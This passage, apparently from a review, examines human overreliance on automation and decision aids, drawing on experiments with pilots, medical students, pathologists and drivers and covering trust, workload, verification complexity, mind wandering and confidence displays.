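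On average, participants' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared, the delta rule, shows how this could happen. After each outcome, a person changes the old estimate by a fixed fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

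The outcome is 1 if the automation was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and a person thinks the automation is 99 percent reliable, a single failure lowers that estimate to about 89 percent, which raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.109. This is above the break-even probability of 0.02 from the earlier example, so checking is now worthwhile, and it takes 17 correct outcomes in a row to bring the estimated probability of failure back below 0.02. Someone who gave all past experience equal weight and had seen ten failures in 1,000 cases would raise their estimate only from 0.01 to about 0.011 after another failure.

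Learning of this kind could explain part of the benefit of variable reliability. After ten minutes of low reliability, people raise their estimate of how likely the automation is to fail. The estimate is slow to fall again, so they keep checking even after reliability improves. But automation with constant low reliability fails as often as variable automation does in its low periods, so it should prompt at least as much checking, and in the early experiments it did not seem to.

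A lack of feedback may have contributed. Strickland and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer every time, whereas in the flight simulation an unnoticed fault disappeared. Someone who caught only a third of the failures of the 56 percent reliable automation would, in ten minutes, see it correct nine faults and fail on two or three, so it would look about 79 percent reliable. People who check too little therefore miss evidence that they should check more. However, the variable group faced the same problem during its periods of low reliability and still did well, so the change in reliability seems to matter in itself.

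*Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, confirmed that people often underestimate an aid's reliability. It also found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. This may be because a false alarm draws attention, while a miss can go unnoticed. If so, people could trust an aid too little when it mostly gives false alarms and too much when it mostly misses events, even if the error rate is the same.

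If trust grows during trouble-free use, people should handle the first failure worse than later ones, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. Consistent with this, Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes research in which trust often fell after a malfunction, then recovered and grew as long as nothing else went wrong.

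The evidence that checking follows the same course is weaker. Prinzel cites faster responses to the second missed conflict in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, but the aided students improved by only two seconds on average. A clearer test would compare responses to a second failure with responses to a first failure at the same point in the session, so that fatigue and practice would affect both equally.

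### Does stated trust predict checking?

Questionnaires provide only weak evidence that people check less because they trust more. An older scale measures complacency potential, a person's general tendency towards complacency, mostly through questions about trust in devices such as cash machines. In the online survey by Merritt and colleagues, people's views on monitoring were still linked to how much they intended to check after the researchers controlled for the older scale and for people's general tendency to trust machines, so these views added information that trust did not provide. Trust may still have some effect, since Merritt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which higher trust went with less effective monitoring.

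The link may be weak partly because people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. A pilot could trust an autopilot highly and still prefer to fly by hand. Research that Prinzel reviews suggests that the decision to rely on automation depends on trust, self-confidence, workload and skill together. In Prinzel's own study, people's confidence in their ability to monitor appeared to reduce the potential for complacency. But it also limited their use of automation to manage their workload, so training that raises confidence could have this drawback too.

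Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared stated trust with behaviour in a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen military aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, did four simulated flight tasks at once in four five-minute trials. They could hand any task to automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable, on their own initiative or after a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold. They rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial.

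Neither rating predicted how much the aviators used the automation. Reliability did not significantly affect use either, though five minutes may be too short to tell 70 percent reliability from 90 percent. Workload did predict whether aviators followed prompts. On the simulator's own scale, their average workload rating was 20.8 for tasks in which they followed a prompt and 15.9 for tasks in which they did not. This fits the idea that busy people accept help because doing the work themselves has become harder.

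The study provides less evidence about overreliance, because Ranes and colleagues recorded how long the automation was on, not how often the aviators checked it. An aviator could hand over a task and still watch it closely. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this did happen, because using the automation more did not reduce reported workload. The study also had only 17 people, so a simple correlation between general trust and behaviour would need to be about 0.48 to reach statistical significance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

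In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) examined both trust and workload in a much larger group of 204 students. The students had to prevent conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, while for the other half it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. In both conditions it failed on six of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve. Every three minutes, the task paused while they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each failure, the researchers averaged the two most recent sets of ratings and compared them with that student's own average.

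When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. A student who would normally resolve 80 percent of such conflicts would then resolve about 70 percent. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4. When trust rose by one point, the odds of success were 1.36 times higher, whereas an account based on complacency would predict lower odds.

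These results differ from those of an earlier experiment by the same group with 102 students. In that experiment, students resolved missed conflicts more slowly when their trust rose above its usual level, especially if they were already more trusting than others, and workload had no effect. One condition of the new study repeated that experiment. In that condition, trust had no significant effect, but higher workload made students less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Griffiths and colleagues note that workload ratings were higher in the new study, which may have made an effect of workload easier to detect.

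The researchers suggest that a rise in trust may mean that a student has become better at predicting what the automation will do, which would help the student spot its failures. Alternatively, a difficult spell of traffic could make students feel busier, trust the automation less and miss more conflicts, even if trust itself made no difference. The analysis cannot rule this out, because the researchers modelled each rating separately and so did not estimate the effect of trust at a given level of workload. The workload result also does not prove that busy students checked less, because they may have looked at the right aircraft and misjudged the paths.

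Differences between people were much less informative. Across both conditions, students who reported more trust or workload than others were neither better nor worse at resolving missed conflicts. If change within a person is what matters, a single questionnaire before the task will tend to miss it. This may explain some of the weak results for stated trust, though the failure to replicate is a reason not to rely on the newer finding either.

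### Handing the task back

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides stronger evidence that workload is not the whole explanation. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks while supervising automated engine monitoring for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard were given the task back. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

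All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had received the task back detected significantly more. Selection could explain some of the second group's gain, because people chosen for a poor score tend to do better next time anyway, but not the first group's, since everyone in that group received the task back.

Workload alone does not easily explain this result. Participants had the same tasks in the last 40 minutes as in the first 40, so their detection should have returned to its earlier level once the automation took over again. The ten manual minutes must have had a lasting effect. People may have learned that engine faults were more common than they had thought, which would raise their estimate of *p*. They may have become better at recognising faults, which would make each check more useful. The interruption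 may also have refreshed their attention. Better recognition seems the least likely explanation, because extra manual practice before the automated sessions did not help in the experiment by Sharma and Singh.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that a single learning process could produce these effects. Its connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them, reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the recovery after people take back control. This makes a learning explanation more plausible, but reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones, and other mechanisms might fit the known results equally well.

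Workload still seems to affect whether handing the task back works. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn describe a one-hour simulation with 24 pilots. Tracking was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easier in between. One group of eight received help with tracking in the hard periods and took back the engine task for ten minutes in the easier one. A second group received help when tracking was easier and took back the engine task when it was hard. A third group received no help and did not take back the engine task.

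The first group detected significantly more automation failures than the other two and kept this advantage into the final 20 minutes, after the engine task had been automated again. The second group did no better than the third. If doing the engine task manually only reminded pilots that engines develop faults, it should also have helped the second group. Perhaps pilots in the second group were too busy with the tracking to learn much from the manual period.

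But the first group also had help with tracking in the final period, while the other groups tracked without it. Its better monitoring at the end could therefore have come from the earlier manual practice, the lighter workload at the time, or both. Separating these effects would have required another group that took back the engine task in the easy period and received no help with tracking.

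## Overreliance when there is only one task

Competing tasks cannot fully explain overreliance, because a doctor with nothing else to attend to can still accept a wrong automated warning about a prescription. Human factors researchers, including Parasuraman and Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, long linked overreliance to multitasking. They did so partly because people who only had to watch the gauges in early flight simulations caught nearly every fault. If overreliance also occurs in single tasks, either workload matters less than those experiments implied, or a single task can be demanding enough to cause it.

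### Verification complexity

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high *verification complexity*, meaning it was hard to work out whether the automation was correct. The review compared evidence from human factors and health care. Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, of which 40 met their criteria, six of them in health care. To qualify, a study had to report errors people made when assisted by automation, and its participants had to be able to check the automation and do the task without it.

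*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) in which people monitored readings less well when the readings were harder to check. In the simpler version of the task, the gauges had danger zones marked on them, so people could tell at a glance whether a reading was normal. In the harder version, they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four different types of reading. Diagnosis usually takes even more steps. To verify a warning that two drugs are dangerous together, a doctor has to find the right entry in a drug reference, read it, and decide whether it applies to the patient.

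Multitasking and verification complexity both raise *c*, the cost of a check in the checking inequality, but in different ways. Glancing at a gauge is easy for a pilot, so most of *c* comes from neglecting the tracking task during the glance. A doctor with one prescription to write has no other task to neglect, but the check may take a minute of careful reading. This would explain why a single task can lead to overreliance in diagnosis but not with simple gauges. Lyell and colleagues add that complexity seems to accumulate across simultaneous tasks, so several easy checks could be as demanding as one hard one.

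Verification complexity can also cause errors even when people check just as much, because someone who completes a hard check may still get the wrong answer. Only an unaided baseline can separate these errors from those caused by checking less, and Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether the difference from such a baseline was statistically significant. Diagnosis also differs from monitoring in other ways. For example, a diagnostic aid offers an answer, while a monitoring aid mostly gives people nothing to react to. The review is therefore good evidence that automation bias occurs in single tasks, but weaker evidence that verification complexity is the reason.

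Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also link automation bias more closely to cognitive load (roughly, the mental part of workload) than to multitasking. But they cite Lyell and Coiera for this point, so their paper is not independent support for it.

### An experiment with wrong prescribing alerts

Lyell, Coiera and several colleagues then tested the role of load directly. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe medicines on a simulated hospital system. Each student worked through nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

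In three scenarios, the system gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, as a baseline. Students could open a drug reference at any time and had no time limit. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check them against the reference.

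The researchers also varied the complexity of the scenarios. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. If any medicine could conflict with any other medicine or fact, a simple scenario has 12 possible conflicts and a complex one has 100. In some of the simple scenarios, a new task interrupted the student while they were reading about a drug. The student had to find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose before continuing.

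The table gives the percentage of students who made each error. Prescribing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and leaving out the safe medicine because of the false alert was a commission error. The figures for interrupted scenarios cover only the students who experienced the interruption.

| Error and type of alert | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 45.8 | 54.8 | 48.3 |
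| Missed the dangerous medicine, correct alert | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, wrong alerts | 79.2 | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Left out the safe medicine, no alerts | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Left out the safe medicine, wrong alerts | 69.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Wrong alerts increased omission errors by 25 to 33 percentage points and commission errors by 52 to 66 points, and all of these increases were significant. The students had only one task, so this is clear evidence of overreliance without multitasking.

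Some reliance was reasonable, given what the researchers had said about the alerts' accuracy. Correct alerts reduced missed errors from about half to about 8 percent. If the alerts had been right 95 percent of the time, students who behaved the same way would have missed only about 12 percent of the dangerous medicines. But in the experiment, the alerts were wrong in half the scenarios that had them, and the students did not check enough to discover this.

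When the alerts were wrong, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in complex scenarios than in simple ones, but neither difference was significant. Interruptions had no significant effect either. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the partly completed orders on the screen may have reminded students where they had stopped.

These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in simple scenarios as in complex ones, so the extra information may not have made the errors much harder to find. The complex scenarios also gave students more to check, but each medicine was no harder to look up. The experiment therefore tested the amount of checking more than verification complexity, which refers to the difficulty of each check.

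Goddard and colleagues' (2014) study of family doctors partly avoids the first problem. Doctors without decision support were less accurate on difficult cases than on medium ones, so difficulty did have an effect, but it did not affect how often doctors made commission errors.

### Cognitive load and time spent checking

In a second analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera asked whether high cognitive load was causing the errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that students who made omission errors had significantly lower cognitive load than students who did not. Commission errors showed no such difference. Students also found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding than the simple ones, but the extra information in them did not increase overreliance.

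The 2019 paper is a third analysis and covers how the students checked. The system had logged when each student opened the drug reference and how long they spent reading it. The researchers left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruptions came while students were reading.

Students who made omission errors spent 24.7 percent of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4 percent for those who did not. When the alerts were wrong, students who made commission errors spent 23.6 percent of their time on it, compared with 29.7 percent for those who did not. These gaps are significant but small, about six and ten seconds in the median simple scenario, which took two minutes and 45 seconds. These comparisons include only the roughly two-thirds of scenarios in which the student opened the reference at least once. Eleven students never opened it.

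Students also generally made more errors when they did not open the relevant page, but even among those who opened it, 35 percent missed the dangerous medicine when they had no alerts and 46 percent missed it when the alerts were wrong. About 46 percent of those who looked up the medicine in a false alert still left it out, although the page contradicted the alert. Pilots and students in flight simulations similarly missed faults on gauges right in front of them.

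The alerts reduced checking. Students spent 34 percent of their time on the reference when they had no alerts, 26.6 percent when the alerts were wrong and 18.2 percent when they were correct. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison between students who made errors and those who did not, because the researchers decided which scenarios had alerts. In the other comparison, careful students may both read more and make fewer mistakes. But before the scenarios without alerts, the researchers told students that the alerts were off and advised them to use the reference, which may explain some of the extra reading.

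Complexity reduced the share of time spent checking from 33.6 percent to 19.5 percent. But complex scenarios took longer (a median of five minutes and 25 seconds), so total reading time was similar, at roughly 55 seconds for simple scenarios and 63 for complex ones. That is about 18 seconds per medicine on the list in simple scenarios and eight in complex ones. This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages from a statistical model, but it suggests that students did not read much more when they had much more to check. It is unclear why this did not lead to more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full effect.

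### Why low load might go with missed errors

Students who made omission errors had a low load. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera explain this with the idea of the "cognitive miser", a person who prefers a quick, adequate answer to a slower, more accurate one. On this reading, relying on the aid lowers the load, because a student who leaves the search for dangerous medicines to the alerts has less to think about.

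Low effort could also be a cause of overreliance rather than a result of it. A tired or uninterested student may put in little effort from the start and rely on the alerts because that is the easiest way to finish. Students who made errors without any alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern of low effort, which suggests that something other than automation can also cause low effort.

The two readings have different implications for design. If reliance reduces effort, showing people that the alerts are often wrong should make them work harder. If low engagement causes reliance, the same information may do little, because someone who is not trying will probably not act on it.

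The data cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers controlled the alerts and the complexity of the scenarios, but not how much effort students made. They measured load, reading and errors during the same few minutes of work, so it is hard to tell which came first. They could have measured effort before switching on the alerts. If the students who made little effort at that stage later relied most on the alerts, low engagement would be the more likely cause. Another useful test would be to pay some students for every dangerous medicine they found, since this would change effort directly.

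Alternatively, finding an error may raise the load. A student who notices a dangerous medicine has to look it up and decide what to do, while a student who misses it just moves on. This would explain why load did not differ for commission errors, since every student who received a false alert had to deal with it. Under the other two readings, we would expect lower load among students who accepted false alerts as well.

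The effort of checking could still be a cause of overreliance. Measures of load reflect the work people actually do, so people can keep their load low by skipping checks that would be hard work. Low load among people who miss errors therefore suggests that they weren't overwhelmed, but they may still have been avoiding effort.

### Pathologists under time pressure

A time limit makes a task more demanding without adding a second task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a time limit in a study of 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were qualified pathologists and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, which helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. They first did this alone, and at least two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images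 with an AI system that gave its own estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

The researchers measured how much weight each expert gave to the AI's advice:

weight = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|).

Here "own" is the expert's first-round estimate and "final" is the estimate made with the AI's help. If an expert first estimated 20 percent and the AI predicted 40, a final answer of 20 gives a weight of 0, 30 gives 0.5, and 40 gives 1.

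The average weight was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a significant increase (*p* = 0.017). But the measure does not account for the direction of the change. In the example, an expert who moved away from the AI's prediction, from 20 to 10, would get a weight of 0.25, the same as one who moved towards it, from 20 to 25. People's estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, and the formula counts some of this variation as use of advice. If time pressure makes estimates more variable, the weight could rise even if the AI had no more influence than before. A group that estimated the images twice without the AI would have shown how large this effect was.

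Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which does take direction into account. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This makes a real shift towards the AI more likely, but erratic estimates remain a problem because a hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert would think on a second look.

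Even if the shift is real, it may not be overreliance. Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points when they had plenty of time and 15.3 when they were hurried. People whose own judgment has become less accurate should give more weight to advice. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is

(own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²).

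If we assume that the AI was as accurate as an expert with plenty of time, the best weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 under time pressure, about as much as the measured weight rose. With the AI's help, the average error fell to 11.7 points without the time limit and 12.2 with it, so the experts benefited at least as much from the advice under time pressure.

A more direct sign of overreliance is how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. Experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one, in line with wrong AI advice, in 19 of 280 cases with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. The rates were identical, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure.

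The errors made under time pressure averaged 27.8 points from the true value, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues review earlier experiments on time pressure, which also had conflicting results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with the help of AI, and found that those with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Zong and Guo (2022) studied price judgments and found that time pressure had no significant effect on how closely people stuck to the first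 figure they saw.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that using advice also takes time. Accepting a single number from an aid is faster than working out the answer, but when people have to read and interpret the advice, ignoring it may be quicker. If so, time pressure would increase reliance only where following the aid is the quickest option.

### Low demand and mind wandering

People can also miss failures because the task demands too little of them. The students in the prescribing experiment had a decision to make every minute or so, but someone who supervises reliable automation may have nothing to do for hours. Over that time, they can become worse at detecting rare and unpredictable signals (the *vigilance decrement*) and start to think about something else (*mind wandering*).

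In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) reviewed evidence linking mind wandering to automation. In the studies they cite, people spent 24 to 60 percent of their time thinking about things unrelated to what they were doing. Their minds wandered more when a task was monotonous, easy or long, and supervising reliable automation is often all three.

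The most relevant experiment in the review is by Casner and Schooler, who had pilots fly the approach to landing in a simulator with different levels of automation. They asked the pilots at set moments what they were thinking about. When pilots were not interacting with the system, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation. They tended to use the attention that automation freed to think about unrelated things rather than to plan the rest of the flight. This is direct evidence against the hope that people will use the effort they save to supervise automation better. Mind wandering also led pilots to forget reports they had been told to make, though this is different from missing an automation failure.

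Brain recordings suggest how mind wandering could make people miss failures. Gouraud and colleagues describe experiments in which alpha waves, a rhythm of electrical activity in the brain, grew stronger at the back of the head while people's minds wandered. Other research links these waves to the suppression of sensory input. If the brain suppresses what the eyes take in, a person could look straight at a warning without noticing it. Mind wandering may also sustain itself. In a model by Smallwood and colleagues, people who miss details understand the situation less well, so it holds their attention less, and they miss even more.

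High reliability could make this worse. Manly and colleagues found that people doing an attention task without automation were much better at detecting a signal when it was more common. Reliable automation makes failures rare, so people might become worse at detecting them even if their trust in the system stayed the same.

Lapses of vigilance also seem to be common in practice. Gouraud and colleagues cite Mosier and colleagues' analysis of incident reports, in which 77 percent of suspected overreliance cases involved a probable failure of vigilance. The objection about circularity may apply here, since the analysts identified both the overreliance and the failures of vigilance from the same reports.

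It is also unclear whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the reverse. People who trust a system may decide that it needs little attention and let their minds wander. Or their minds may wander first because the task is dull, and when nothing bad happens, they may conclude that close supervision is unnecessary. Gouraud and colleagues leave the question open. An experimenter could study it by asking people about their trust and their thoughts at intervals during a long session and seeing which changed first.

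The term "low demand" can be misleading. Gouraud and colleagues note that many studies have found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, although the person has little to do. Staying alert for a rare event takes continuous effort, so the monitoring load can be high even during a dull hour.

If people miss failures both when a task demands too much and when it demands too little, the relationship between workload and overreliance is U-shaped. An experiment that compares only two levels of workload could then find that extra work increases overreliance, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on where the two levels fall. This may explain some of the conflicting results. Testing it would require at least three levels of workload in the same task, with the automation's reliability and the difficulty of each check held constant.

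## What constant cues do

A constant cue could help both overloaded and bored people, because they don't have to remember to check. But it also changes where they look, and it can become one more thing to monitor.

Constant cues take several forms. A confidence display shows how likely the automation is to be right, either continuously or beside every piece of advice. Highlighting marks every item that might matter, such as all the vehicles in a drone's video, so it guides people's search the whole time. An alarm sounds for every event of a given kind, as when a car beeps at each hazard it detects. People have to keep looking at a display that changes, but they don't have to watch for an alarm.

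### Confidence displays

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found that pilots benefited from a continuously updated display of a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The first group probably did worse because overall reliability does not show which piece of advice to doubt.

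The result may depend a lot on how often the low-confidence advice was wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that McGuirl and Sarter's aid was correct on 89 percent of trials when its confidence was high but only 25 percent when it was low. If there were two possible responses, a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would have been right on 75 percent of those trials without checking anything. Some pilots reported always rejecting such advice, including the 25 percent that was correct.

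Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information in a task where that strategy would fail. They had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For about half of the students, it also labeled its confidence in each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers correctly told these students that the aid was right 90 percent of the time with the first label and 60 percent with the second.

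The experiment also varied transparency, or how much of the aid's reasoning students could see. For 100 missions, students saw only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. For the other 100, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, and a graph of how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. If the aid had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could spot the mistake. The table shows average results, with workload on a scale from 1 to 10.

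| Condition | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 86% | 72% | 11.7 s | 4.5 |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 10.7 s | 4.2 |
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% | 11.3 s | 4.4 |
| Confidence shown | 89% | 72% | 11.1 s | 4.3 |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s | 4.5 |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s | 4.2 |

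Greater transparency made students faster and more accurate and lowered their workload, perhaps because the graph showed calculations they would otherwise have done themselves. Their accuracy improved because they accepted more correct advice, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. Transparency therefore reduced disuse but left overreliance about the same. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

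Confidence information had no significant overall effect on any measure, although the students did use it. When the aid's confidence was only moderate, they rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct, took longer and found the mission harder. When its confidence was high, the opposite happened, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Students had little to gain from the labels. Even when advice is right only 60 percent of the time, accepting it is better than rejecting it, so the label should never change the decision of someone who does not check. It can help only by showing where a check is most useful. Based on the figures in the table, students chose correctly on about 82 percent of the somewhat confident missions, well above the 60 percent they would have got by accepting all the advice. On the highly confident missions they chose correctly about 88 percent of the time,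 slightly below the 90 percent they would have got by accepting everything, so any checking they did there gained them nothing on average. Accepting all of that advice, however, would have improved their overall score by less than one percentage point.

Displaying reliability may also fail to help people who already rely on a system too much. In a drone experiment (Okamura and Yamada, 2020, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*), an always-visible indicator did not change these users' choices.

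### When the confidence figure is wrong

The labels in the vehicle task were accurate, but many AI systems report more or less confidence than their performance warrants. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60 percent in one group, 70 percent in another and 80 percent in the third.

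The AI's overconfidence increased people's adoption of wrong advice from 28 to 41 percent, and its underconfidence increased their rejection of correct advice from 73 to 83 percent. The AI's suggestions improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its performance, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. This is unsurprising because a ten-point gap is hard to notice from experience. Even someone who kept count would need about 80 outcomes to clearly distinguish a true rate of 70 percent from a claimed 80 percent.

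Li and colleagues then ran the experiment with another 126 people, telling them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and giving them feedback on each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also distrusted its correct suggestions, and their final results were no better. Correcting a confidence display seems better than telling users it is wrong.

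A separate model trained to predict when the automation is wrong can produce a better confidence score. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared such a score with the probability that an image classifier assigns to its own label, a common but often misleading measure of confidence. The classifier was 80 percent accurate in both cases, so it mislabelled about ten of the 50 images in a session. In the first round, people left an average of 4.8 errors uncorrected with the ordinary score and 2.4 with the trained one. That round had only eight participants, all familiar with AI. The score also determined when the classifier prompted people for help, so the benefit may have come from better-timed prompts rather than from the displayed score.

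### Cues that point to the wrong place

Highlights and arrows help by shortening a search. Suppose that a room contains *n* similar objects and a person needs *T* seconds to inspect each one. The person will find the target after inspecting half of them on average, so the search takes

*a* + *nT*/2

seconds, where *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A cue that marks the right object reduces this to *a* + *T*. From an earlier experiment in which perfect cues cut search time from ten seconds to five, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, estimated that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.29.

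Another experiment tested what happens when cues are sometimes wrong. Fifty-six people wore a headset that overlaid images on their view of the room and searched among 48 objects for one they had just seen. Some had no help. Others had an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target that stayed in view. The cue was always right for one group and wrong on 17 percent of trials for another. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but when cues were wrong, people blindly followed the most effective one more often than the others.

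People could have searched quickly without following the cue blindly. By the estimates above, an unaided search of 48 objects takes about 11.6 seconds. A person who glances at the cued object and searches the rest only when it is wrong would average about six seconds, even with a cue that errs 17 percent of the time. This assumes that a glance is enough to reject a wrong object, which may be optimistic. People following the arrow had to compare the object with their memory of the target, while those with the picture could compare the two directly. The arrow may therefore have produced more errors partly because it made checking harder, not only because it was more compelling.

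Warden's team describes an earlier experiment by Yeh and colleagues in which soldiers showed a similar pattern. The soldiers looked for enemy targets with a cue that was 85 percent reliable. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right, but caused more trouble when the cue marked something that was not a target.

A correct cue can also cause errors by drawing attention away from everything it does not mark, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. This fits the finding from the flight simulations that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies.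 It also implies that a more accurate cue could cause more of these omission errors.

The newest evidence for tunnelling is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected but more important target that never was. Cues made searches more efficient in all three experiments, and people tended to follow wrong cues, but there was only a trend towards missing the important target. The evidence that people follow wrong cues is therefore stronger than the evidence for tunnelling, and the size of the tunnelling effect remains uncertain.

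### Whether constant cues raise workload

A common argument for adaptive cues is that people have to keep monitoring constant cues, which raises their workload. Warmsley and colleagues make this argument and cite two studies to support it.

The stronger of these is *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), a driving-simulator experiment with 34 people. A car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the participants did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog made the car's sensors less certain. Half of the participants saw this uncertainty displayed as an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The display also turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased. At the end, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, the car asked the driver to take over.

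Drivers with the display reported more effort, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for those without it. The difference was large (*p* < 0.001) and would remain significant after correction for testing six workload scales. The other five scales, including mental demand and time pressure, showed no significant difference. Eye tracking indicates that some of the effort went into watching the display, which took up about 12 percent of the drivers' viewing time before the takeover. In interviews, they complained of having to watch it constantly for changes. They also completed fewer search tasks than drivers without the display, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty.

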